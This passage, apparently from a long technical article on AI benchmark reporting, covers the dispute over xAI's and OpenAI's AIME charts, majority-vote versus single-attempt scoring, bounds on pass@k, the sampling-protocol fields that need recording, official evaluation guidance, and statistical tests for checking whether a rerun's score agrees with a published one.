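But the two companies used votes to support different comparisons. Data Phoenix argues that OpenAI wanted to show that o3-mini-high could beat o1 with a single attempt, even when o1 used a vote. On AIME 2024, o3-mini-high scored 83.6% with single attempts, and OpenAI had earlier reported 83.3% for o1 with a vote. That lead is far too small to mean much, but the mismatch in scoring put OpenAI's new model at a disadvantage, while the mismatch in xAI's chart favoured xAI's new models. OpenAI's objection to the AIME 2025 ranking was therefore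 sound, even though its own charts had used the same format.

### The comparison under one rule

*MathArena* later published results for several of the models, with four attempts per problem and no voting. The table shows these results beside xAI's figures for AIME 2025.

| Model | Single attempts, xAI | Single attempts, *MathArena* | Vote over 64, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | none | 93.3% |
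| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | none | 86.7% | none |
| o1 (medium effort) | none | 81.7% | none |

When all models are scored on single attempts, o3-mini-high leads Grok 3 by 9.4 points and Grok 3 mini by about 5. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) also found both Grok models behind o3-mini-high on single attempts, with Grok 3 slightly behind o1 at medium effort as well. In the *MathArena* runs, o3-mini-high's lead over Grok 3 mini is 104 correct attempts to 98, out of 120 each, a gap that chance could easily produce.

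Power's claim that o3-mini was better in every evaluation was overstated if it included Grok 3 mini. On HMMT, a harder university-run competition, *MathArena* reports scores of 74.2% for Grok 3 mini and 67.5% for o3-mini-high. But xAI said at launch that its models were still in training, so *MathArena* may have tested a later version.

Majority-vote scores can't be compared without one for o3-mini-high. Adding a standard amount to its 86.7% wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the gain from voting over 64 attempts varies widely in these AIME results from OpenAI, xAI and the DeepSeek table.

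| Model | AIME year | Single attempts | Vote over 64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| Grok 3 mini | 2025 | 82% | 90.8% | 8.8 |
| o1 | 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 16.0% | 26.7% | 10.7 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 2025 | 77.3% | 93.3% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 63.6% | 80.0% | 16.4 |

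To match Grok 3's vote score, o3-mini-high would have needed 6.6 more points, or two more problems. Most gains in the table are larger than that, but a model that already solves 87% of the problems has less room to improve.

Voting also reverses the order of xAI's models. Grok 3 mini leads Grok 3 by 4.7 points on single attempts but trails it by 2.5 points under majority vote. The 2.5-point gap is less than one problem out of 30, so it may be due to chance.

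If each problem scores either 0 or 1, a single vote per problem could produce Grok 3's 93.3% (28 of 30 problems) but not Grok 3 mini's 90.8% (about 27.2 problems). xAI may have averaged several votes or given partial credit for ties, but its announcement does not explain this, so anyone rerunning the evaluation would have to guess.

PhoneWorld reports that an outside observer made a new chart with cons@64 scores for nearly all the models. It also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that nobody knew how much computing each model had needed to reach its best score. Giving every model the same number of attempts does not resolve this, because the price of an attempt varies by model. In *MathArena*'s runs, one pass through a competition cost about $1.92 for o3-mini-high and $0.32 for Grok 3 mini, so six attempts by Grok 3 mini cost as much as one by o3-mini-high. A 64-attempt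 vote with Grok 3 mini would have cost about $20 per competition, roughly ten times as much as a single pass with o3-mini-high.

### Reporting after the dispute

Some later reports make the average of single attempts the main score and give the vote separately, if at all. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, from April 2025, reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with single attempts and gives its score from a vote over eight attempts, 100%, in brackets. The model could run Python code, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare these scores with those of models without tools. Independent testers mostly avoided votes on AIME. *MathArena* averaged four attempts per problem, and Vals AI averaged eight.

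xAI took a different approach with Grok 4 in July 2025. It sold a version called Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel and compares their outputs, and reported its scores separately. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Heavy. Scoring the combined answer is reasonable here, because that is what customers receive.

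Such a system can be hard to rerun even when its scores are labeled separately. When xAI commissioned Epoch AI to assess Grok 4's mathematical ability, Grok 4 Heavy had no API, which limited how Epoch AI could test it. xAI suggested sampling the standard model several times and looking at the best solution as a rough approximation. That is a form of best-of-n in which the tester chooses the best solution, and it could produce a higher or lower score than Heavy's own method.

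Newer models also score so high on AIME that voting can add little. Vals AI's *AIME leaderboard* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13% and Grok 4.20 at 96.46%, both above the 93.3% that Grok 3 reached with 64 attempts per problem. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

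## What a report must record before its score can be rerun

A developer may publish a score under one rule while an outsider reruns the evaluation under another. The two scores can still be compared if one can be converted into the other, which depends on what else the developer published.

### Converting a headline score

Suppose a report gives only a pass@1 of m, and an outsider has measured pass@10. The outsider cannot calculate the developer's pass@10 from m, but can calculate a range that must contain it. For any k, pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k.

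To prove this, write f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k for the pass@k of an item with success chance p. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of f(p) over the items, and m is the average of p.

The lower limit holds because multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by itself cannot increase it, so (1 − p)^k is never larger than 1 − p. This means f(p) is at least p for every item, and the average of f(p) is at least m.

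The upper limit holds because the slope of f, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), falls as p rises, so the curve never rises above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at p = m has height f(m) + s(p − m), where s is the slope of f at m. Since p − m averages zero over all the items, the tangent's average height is f(m), and the average of f(p) cannot exceed f(m) = 1 − (1 − m)^k.

These are the tightest limits on pass@k that m alone allows. Pass@k equals the lower limit, m, if the model always solves some items and never solves the rest, and it equals the upper limit if every item has the same chance of being solved.

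The three HumanEval problems have a pass@1 of 0.358, so their pass@10 must lie between 0.358 and 0.988. The true value is 0.631. The range gets wider as k grows. GPT-Neo's pass@1 of 6.4% on the full benchmark is consistent with any pass@100 from 6.4% to 99.9%, and the measured score was 21.3%.

A pass@k score doesn't determine pass@1 either. If a report gives only a pass@k of M, pass@1 lies between 1 − (1 − M)^(1/k) and M. For example, a pass@10 of 0.631 could come from a model with a pass@1 as low as 0.095. If a report gives only a pass@1 of m, pass^k lies between m^k and m, because the curve p^k bends upwards.

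Publishing pass@2 alongside pass@1 narrows the possible range for pass@10 considerably. The three problems have a pass@2 of 0.437, which, together with their pass@1, puts pass@10 between 0.459 and 0.802. At the low end, the model never solves 54% of the items and has a 0.78 chance per attempt on each of the others. At the high end, it always solves 27% and has a 0.12 chance per attempt on each of the others. Both benchmarks would have the same pass@1 and pass@2.

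### Counts, answers and selectors

If a report gives the number of samples (n) and the number of correct samples (c) for every item, an outsider can calculate unbiased estimates of pass@j and pass^j for every j up to n.

If n is the same for every item, a short tally contains enough information. In five runs of the 50 desktop tasks discussed earlier, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 tasks five times, two tasks four times and six tasks never. From those numbers a reader can work out that pass^3 was

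(42 + 2 × C(4, 3)/C(5, 3)) / 50 = 42.8/50 = 85.6%.

A developer can publish the same information as a complete pass@k curve, if it prints enough decimal places. The value at k = n gives the share of items with no successes, the value at k = n − 1 then gives the share with exactly one, and so on down to k = 1. But neither a tally nor a curve shows which items the model solved, so an outsider cannot use either to compare two runs item by item or to notice that an item is missing.

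The table shows what other records add.

| Published record | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|
| One pass@1 score | Limits on pass@k and pass^k |
| Attempts and successes for each item | Mean success, and pass@j and pass^j for every j up to n |
| Every final answer, with the answer key | All of the above, majority votes, and new scores if someone corrects the key |
| Every attempt, with the selector's choices | All of the above, and the published best-of-n score |
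| Every attempt, with the selector itself | All of the above, and best-of-n scores for new attempts |

### The fields of a sampling protocol

An outsider who wants to generate new attempts also needs the sampling protocol. Changing any of the following fields can change the score, even with the same model and questions.

| Field | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per item (n) | It sets the noise and the largest k that anyone can estimate without bias |
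| Attempts the metric allows (k) | Pass@k rises with k, and pass^k falls |
| Aggregation rule | Mean success, a vote and pass@k measure different things |
| Estimator | The plug-in formulas have a bias that depends on n |
| Temperature, and how the developer chose it | The best temperature can differ for each k |
| Limits on tokens, turns and time | An unfinished attempt usually counts as a failure |
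| Treatment of ties and blank answers | Either can change who wins a vote |
| Retries after infrastructure faults | Replacing a lost attempt and ignoring it give different scores |
| Dropped items | The remaining items may be easier or harder |
| Runs counted | Someone may have chosen the runs after seeing their scores |

A report of a best-of-n score must also record the selector. Earlier sections covered most of the other fields, but not lost attempts, dropped items or the choice of runs.

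Suppose an evaluator plans three attempts at an item, the model has a 0.6 chance of solving it on each attempt, and a server crash destroys one attempt. The table gives the item's expected score under each way of handling the lost attempt.

| What the evaluator does | Mean success | At least one success | Only successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the lost attempt | 0.60 | 0.936 | 0.216 |
| Leaves it out | 0.60 | 0.840 | 0.360 |
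| Counts it as a failure | 0.40 | 0.840 | 0 |

Leaving out attempts lost to crashes does not bias mean success if crashes happen at random. But if long attempts crash more often, and the model usually fails on the tasks that need long attempts, leaving out the crashed ones raises the score.

In the APEX-Accounting benchmark, Benchek and colleagues score a run as zero if the model caused the failure and exclude it from every metric if something else did. This seems to have affected which tasks they counted. If every task had eight counted runs, a pass@8 score would be a whole number of tasks out of 160. The published scores of 21.5% and 20.1% don't match any such fraction, but they would fit 34 tasks out of 158 and 32 out of 159, so each model's score is probably based on a slightly different set of tasks.

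Developers sometimes drop items on purpose. OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified on 477 of the 500 tasks from o3-mini onwards, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23. An outsider who knows which tasks were dropped can leave them out of the rerun or score them separately.

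The choice of runs matters when an evaluator makes more runs than the score uses. Benchek and colleagues made eight runs per task but averaged only three for their main score. They sorted the runs by identification code and took the first three. The codes are unrelated to the results, so this choice adds no bias. Taking the three highest-scoring of eight complete runs would raise the average by about 0.9 standard deviations. A reader who knew only that the score was "an average of three runs" could not tell which method was used.

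### A protocol written out in full

In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a faster way to train coding agents. They had to test their agents and those trained by other methods in exactly the same way, and they report nearly every field in the list.

Their main metric is pass@3, with three independent attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 66 in Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Since n equals k, this is the simple method that Kulal and colleagues used in 2019, and the printed formula confirms this.

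Kang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and did not restrict which tokens the model could draw. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, with up to 1,024 generated tokens per turn and 16,384 in total. They warn that these limits are separate. An agent that generated 1,024 tokens on every turn would reach the total after 16 turns. A rerun that kept the first two limits but omitted the total would allow nearly 19 times as many tokens.

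They rerun an attempt only if an infrastructure fault made it invalid, using the same task, model and random seed, and they keep every retry in the log. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent makes a mistake, refuses or uses up its budget. If a task stays unavailable, they treat the whole evaluation as incomplete rather than drop the task. For every task and attempt, they record success or failure, along with the versions of the benchmark, prompt and testing software.

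They also fixed in advance which results would count. They trained each agent three times with different random seeds and averaged the three scores. They evaluated saved versions of the agent on a schedule, so they could not wait for a favourable version.

This detail lets a reader check how much a result means. With one of the two training methods, ThunderSync beats a rival schedule by 1.52 points on Terminal Bench 4.0. Three agents attempted 66 tasks each, so the lead is three solved tasks out of 198. On SWE-bench Verified, Kang and colleagues set one target at a pass@3 of 74.01%. That figure alone would be compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from 36% to 74%, so it helps that an appendix also reports pass@1 and pass@5.

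The protocol's three attempts are the minimum for pass@3 and give a noisy estimate. An outsider would need the trained models and the complete launch settings for an exact rerun, and the settings are due to be released with the code. Kang and colleagues also tested a GLM model at temperature 1.0, although its developer used 0.7 for the same benchmarks. They acknowledge that their Terminal Bench scores are not interchangeable with leaderboard results from other software or budgets.

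### What official guidance asks for

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document the metric and the aggregation method. It gives pass@k, majority vote and the mean across trials as examples of methods that measure different things. Evaluators should also record the number of trials, the sampling settings, the model version, the company serving the model and the exact version of the code, and keep full logs of inputs and outputs. These records would cover most of the fields in the list.

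The guidance has two limitations for reruns. The network wrote it for third-party evaluators, but most headline scores come from developers. It also does not cover agent evaluations, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. Limits, retries and crashes cause the most trouble in these evaluations.

The network suggests that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings do so on 70–80% of the items and report results on the remaining 20–30%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the published score. A rerun on all 500 would score a different set of tasks, so the report also has to list the tasks in the final set.

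The American counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations. NIST published it in January 2026 as an initial public draft, took comments until 31 March and describes its practices as voluntary. The centre's news list, updated into October 2026, includes no announcement of a final version.

The NIST draft quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They point out that two agents may have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different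 tasks each time, which matters to users. Item-level counts show this difference, which is lost in a mean score. The researchers also ask for the variance of each task's results across runs, but if tasks are scored only as right or wrong, readers can calculate it from the number of trials, n, and the number correct, c.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the international network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A provider could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording n, k and the aggregation rule.

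The AI Act is binding law. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin. A company that signs the Code commits itself to reproducible evaluations, while the network's guidance and the NIST draft do not commit anyone to them.

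The Code also affects which rule a developer should choose. Appendix 3.2 asks signatories to test models with methods that bring out their full abilities and match what potential misusers could do, for example by adjusting the computing power spent on each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked eight developers against this requirement and noted that one had reported pass@5 in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 makes sense there because a misuser can try five times. But a regulator would need the item-level counts to compare that result with another company's pass@1.

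### What the published record contains

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information is published. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one field from a minimal list of those needed to repeat the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

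For most evaluations, the list contains only those two fields. For agents, it also includes the testing software, an evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits, and no agent result in the collection had the last two. The list omits the number of attempts, so a result can pass this check even if readers can't tell whether it comes from one attempt per item or 64. The collection stores a metric name with each score, such as pass@1, but a name can cover several procedures, as the earlier sections showed.

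Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and third parties, developers' entries had an average of 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for third parties' entries.

The figure for developers probably makes their reporting look worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues gathered their data from evaluation software, leaderboards and user contributions, so they may have missed a temperature that a developer published in a long PDF. They argue that any platform using the same sources would have the same gaps, which is likely, but this doesn't show that developers never published the missing details. For a reader who relies on leaderboards, it makes little difference whether the details were unpublished or just not collected.

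Reuel and colleagues also checked whether different organisations get the same scores. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare. They found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

The figure shows that disagreement is common where it can be checked, but not that half of all published scores are unreliable. The 181 cases are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the collection, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores chance variation. On the earlier 100-item benchmark, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, two single runs of the same model would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five. Because the protocol fields are missing, readers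 cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from chance, the aggregation rule or the testing software.

Reports also copy scores from one another. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, chosen at random from the 64 linked in a popular software library's documentation. Only eight had rerun the rival models under one set-up, and 22 had copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports. A copied score still reflects its original sampling protocol, and unless the new report states that protocol, its table may compare a majority vote with a single attempt, as xAI's chart did.

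Two language models read and coded the reports for Türkoğlu, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quoted passages exist, but no person checked the coding, so the counts may be off by a few. Türkoğlu also found that only four reports mentioned more than one run. A run here means training the model, so this count is unrelated to the number of attempts per question.

### How developers state their attempts

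The documents that the largest developers publish with their models are better than these averages, at least for well-known benchmarks. The table compares four of their reports on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the largest standard error that luck in the attempts could produce, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| Model | Tasks | Attempts averaged per task | Largest standard error |
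|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | 4 | 1.1 points |
| Google Gemini 3 | apparently all 500 | 10 | 0.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | 1.0 point |

The number of attempts varies widely, but in these four reports that does little to make the scores less comparable, contrary to what critics argue. All four use mean success, which estimates the same quantity whether the developer averages four attempts or 25. The number of attempts changes only the noise, by no more than about a point.

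The differences in tasks and setup are more serious. OpenAI left out 23 tasks. Anthropic turned off extended reasoning for the Claude 4 models, turned it back on for Opus 4.6, and set it to the maximum for Opus 4.7. Google gave its agent three tools, while Anthropic removed one of its three after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rise in score from one Claude model to the next may therefore come partly from the change in settings.

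Changing the number of attempts in a majority vote changes what the score measures. OpenAI used 64 attempts per vote on AIME for o1 but eight for o3, and its announcements give many other scores without the number of attempts.

Developers could fix most of this by publishing one extra file per benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the file would have 500 rows, each with a task's name, the number of valid attempts and the number of successes. OpenAI's readers could then see which 23 tasks were missing, and anyone could calculate Claude's score on the other 477.

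### Cost, leaked questions and late changes

One reason developers publish less than this is cost, which is a fair objection to making more attempts but a weak one to recording those already made. In the accounting benchmark, nine models made 11,520 runs of up to 5 million tokens each. Publishing the full transcripts could mean releasing tens of billions of tokens, but the counts for all nine models would fit in a table with 1,440 entries.

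Filling in forms also takes staff time. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have seldom adopted documentation schemes they must complete by hand, and propose software that extracts the fields from existing records. This should work well for n, c and temperature, since testing software already logs them. Decisions such as which runs to count are harder to extract, because the evaluator may not have written them down.

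Türkoğlu points out that a report that admits it never tested one of its claims looks weaker than one that makes the same claim without the admission. Similarly, a developer that discloses dropped items or selected runs may look worse than rivals that disclose nothing, which is a reason to require the same disclosures from every developer.

Leaking test questions is a more serious danger. If a developer publishes prompts and answers, later models may train on them and score higher without being more capable. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI and the renamed NIST centre kept the 600 questions of their chemistry test, DualChem, private for this reason. Benchek and colleagues also keep their 160 tasks private, but they publish ten practice tasks and will run the main benchmark on any frontier model on request.

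The owner can keep the questions secret in this way and still publish item-level counts, by numbering the questions and releasing n and c for each one. Later testers with access to the benchmark can use the same numbering, and everyone else can calculate pass@j and pass^j from the counts.

Readers can check even a majority vote without seeing the actual answers if the owner replaces each distinct answer to a question with a letter and says which letter is correct. For example, the answers 12, 15, 12, 12 and 15 become A, B, A, A and B, with B correct, and a reader can recalculate the vote for any group of them. The reader would still have to trust the owner to have given equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, the same letter.

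Late changes are a third obstacle. In the weeks before a release, a team may plan ten runs of a benchmark, lose three to technical faults and report an average over five because nobody has time to repeat the rest. If the team chooses the five without looking at the scores, the average is still an unbiased estimate of pass@1. But it is noisier than an average over all seven valid runs, and the team has no good reason to discard the other two. The team can no longer compute a planned pass@10, but it can use the seven runs to compute pass@k for any k up to 7.

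Problems arise when the published description still lists ten, or when the team picks the five best. Recording n separately for each item avoids the first problem, and the estimators work even when n varies between items, as long as it never falls below k. A rule written before the runs begin avoids the second. The international network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any benchmark in their collection.

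### Leaving the tests to outsiders

Some critics want someone other than the developer to run the evaluations. Under one proposal, a developer would give an independent auditor access to a new model at least a week before release and name the benchmarks it wanted to report. The auditor would run them all under a standard protocol and publish the results on launch day. A developer that preferred its own agent software could have the auditor run the benchmarks with that too, and the auditor would publish both scores.

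This would solve the problem of mismatched rules, because one organisation would choose n, k and the aggregation rule for every company. It would also remove the temptation to pick the best run. Small parts of such a system already exist. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST service that tests models on data their developers cannot see and scores them all with the same metrics. The service starts with models that handle images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that signatories to the European Code must have independent evaluators test their models unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

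The auditor has to confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer released, which is hard through an API. It would also need access to any private selector used to produce a best-of-n score. A week may be too short for a benchmark with thousands of long agent runs, and a late fix to the model would make the results outdated.

Records are also necessary when third parties do the testing. In the comparison by Reuel and colleagues, third parties filled in only 16.6% of the basic fields. If an auditor published only headline scores, a second auditor who got a different result could not explain the gap.

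It would be cheaper for developers to agree on one protocol per benchmark and run it themselves, alongside any other set-up they want to show. For most benchmarks, they could agree to report mean success on every item, with fixed limits on tokens and time and a published table of counts. Each developer could choose the number of attempts to suit its budget, because mean success estimates the same quantity however many attempts are made.

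## Deciding whether a rerun under the same rule agrees with the original

A developer and an outsider can apply the same scoring rule to the same model and items and still get different scores, because the model's answers vary between attempts. To judge whether the rerun agrees with the original, the outsider needs to know how large a gap this variation alone could produce.

Take a benchmark of 30 items where the model has a 0.8 chance of solving each one. The developer averages 64 attempts per item, and the outsider makes one. A single attempt at an item has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the standard errors of the two scores are

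√(0.16 / 30) = 7.3 points for the outsider, and

√(0.16 / (30 × 64)) = 0.9 points for the developer.

The variances of independent errors add, so the gap between the scores has a standard error of √(7.3² + 0.9²) = 7.4 points. About 95% of the time, the gap will be smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 14.4 points. A gap of 14 points could therefore be due to chance.

Suppose instead that the model always solves 24 of the items and never solves the other six. Its average is still 80%, but every attempt at a given item has the same result, so the original and the rerun must both score exactly 80%. Any gap, even of one item, means that the model, the set-up or the marking differed. The same average can therefore allow a gap of 14 points or none at all.

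### Luck in the attempts and luck in the choice of items

Many evaluators would still put an error bar on the second benchmark. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, which here gives a standard error of about 7 points. That figure describes how much the score might change with 30 different items of the same kind, so it doesn't apply to a rerun on the same 30.

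*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed items ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy on all similar items ("generalized accuracy"). According to NIST, the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. In an evaluation of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

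Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of an average score over M items as

(variance of the true success chances between items + average variance of an item's measured success rate) / M.

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. In one of their simulations, a model made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, whose success chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 7.3 points with both terms and 2.0 points with the second term alone. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too small for generalizing to new tasks and slightly too large for comparing a rerun on the same tasks.

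Anyone rerunning the same items should count only the second term, because both runs use the same easy and hard items. An outsider who writes new items has to count both terms.

Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates the two kinds of variation. It needs extra assumptions but gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They used it to compare two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models' results on any one question were less consistent in the logic task, while the table questions differed more from each other. With equal numbers of questions and attempts, reruns of the logic task would therefore vary more.

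### Calculating the allowed gap from what the developer published

An outsider who knows only the developer's average, m, can calculate the most that luck could contribute. The average of p(1 − p) over the items cannot exceed m(1 − m), so the standard error of the gap is at most

√[ m(1 − m)/M × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts per item on each side. A gap much larger than twice this figure is hard to blame on luck in the attempts. A smaller gap is ambiguous, because the true standard error could be anywhere from zero to the maximum.

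Item-level counts remove most of the ambiguity about how much a score varies between runs. If a model solved an item in c of n attempts, then c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt, where p is the model's probability of solving the item. In the five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks described earlier, only two tasks had mixed results, with four successes each. Each adds 4 × 1 / (5 × 4) = 0.2 to the total variance, and the other tasks add nothing. The standard error of one further run's score is therefore √0.4 / 50, or 1.3 percentage points. A reader with only the headline score of 87.2% could conclude only that the standard error was at most 4.7 points.

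The estimate from counts can be too low, since the model may have a small chance of solving tasks it never solved in the original run. If it solves one of them in an outsider's rerun, that is not necessarily a discrepancy.

The same method works for pass@k if the outsider uses the variance of the pass@k estimator for each item. For example, if there are 164 items, each with p = 0.05, and the developer makes 200 attempts per item while the outsider makes ten, their pass@10 scores have standard errors of about 0.8 and 3.8 points. Chance alone could then explain a gap of up to 7.7 points.

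Agreement at a large k is also weak evidence of agreement at k = 1. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. The trained version was clearly better on pass@1, but the 95% intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 both included zero. An outsider comparing scores at many values of k needs an error band for the whole curve, as in the crossing test described earlier.

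### Comparing the runs item by item

When both sides publish results for each item, the outsider can make a paired comparison by subtracting one side's result from the other's on every item and averaging the differences. An item that is hard for both sides contributes a difference near zero, so variation in difficulty no longer obscures the gap between their scores.

Milletarì and Kundu's results show how much pairing helps. On 98 retail tasks, the original model averaged 64.0% and the trained one 67.9%, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If these errors were independent, the gap of 3.9 points would have a standard error of 5.9 points and would be too small to distinguish from chance. The paired gap had a standard error of only 0.8 points, so the improvement was almost five standard errors from zero.

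If the developer and the outsider each made one attempt per item, McNemar's test uses only the items that one solved and the other didn't. If nothing has changed, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either side. Suppose the developer solved 80 of 100 items and the outsider solved 74.

| Items only the developer solved | Items only the outsider solved | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
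|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 16 | 10 | 33% |

The gap is 6 points in both rows, but only the first is good evidence of a real difference. The outsider can then inspect those six items, which may all have timed out or hit the same bug in the marking software.

A permutation test handles several attempts per item, even if the two sides made different numbers:

1. For each item, pool the results from both sides.
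2. Deal them out again at random, keeping each side's number of attempts the same.
3. Recalculate the gap between the two average scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the random gap is at least as large as the real one.

Reshuffling the results changes nothing on an item that every attempt solves, so items whose results never vary don't affect the test.

Both tests need records that link the two sides' results for each item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, tested 5,000 problem instances and kept the outcomes for each experimental condition, but did not link them across conditions. It therefore had to compare two conditions using three run averages for each. With linked records, it could have used a paired test without any further model calls.

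### Showing that two scores match

A test may find no significant difference because it is too weak to detect one. In the earlier example of 30 items with a 0.8 chance each, the outsider's copy of the model might be faulty and have only a 0.7 chance. With one attempt per item, that copy would have to solve 19 items or fewer for the gap to exceed 14.4 points. This happens 27% of the time, so the test would miss the fault nearly three times in four.

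To claim a match, the outsider has to show that the gap is smaller than some amount that matters, called the equivalence margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. The first must rule out a gap below the negative margin, and the second must rule out a gap above the positive margin. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both means that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margins. The table shows four possible results with a margin of 5 points.

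| Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −11 to 13 | Inconclusive |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | The scores match |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | There is a small real difference, but the scores match within the margin |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | The scores disagree |

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has results like those in the third row. With a margin of 10 points, 12 models did equally well in both languages. McNemar's test still found a difference for four of them, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points.

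A narrow margin requires a lot of data. In the 30-item example, one attempt per item gives an interval of about 12 points on either side, so the outsider could not show a match within 5 points even if the two scores were identical. With 26 attempts per item, the outsider would have about an 80% chance of showing a match within that margin if the true scores were equal. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests for equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 law-school admission test questions, but not on a single 77-question test, which is too short for that margin.

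The outsider should choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise they could always pick one slightly wider than the interval and claim a match. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data, but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. It classes one replication as inconclusive because the data could rule out only effects of at least 0.43 standard deviations, a margin too wide to be useful.

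The margin should also be smaller than any difference that would change a decision. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, the same size as the effect to be ruled out, and acknowledges that its equivalence result is compatible with an effect of that size. A 5-point margin may suit a buyer choosing between models 15 points apart, but not a developer claiming first place by 2 points. A fixed cut-off, like the 5% that *Evaluation Cards* used to count disagreements, cannot replace the error bars either.

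The outsider should also record which version of the published score the rerun checks. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. One score in the post for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. A rerun that scored 83% would have disagreed with both earlier versions.

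### How much scores vary in practice

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks, using a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws) for each run. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation on a 30-problem benchmark cannot exceed 9.1 points if results on each problem vary independently. The highest standard deviation for AIME'24 in their main results table is 8.9 points.

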